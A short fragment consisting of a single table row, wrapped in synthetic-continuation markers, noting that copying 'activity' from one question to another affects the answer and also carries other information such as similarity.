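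| Copying activity from one question to another | That activity affects the answer | It also carries other information, such as similarity |
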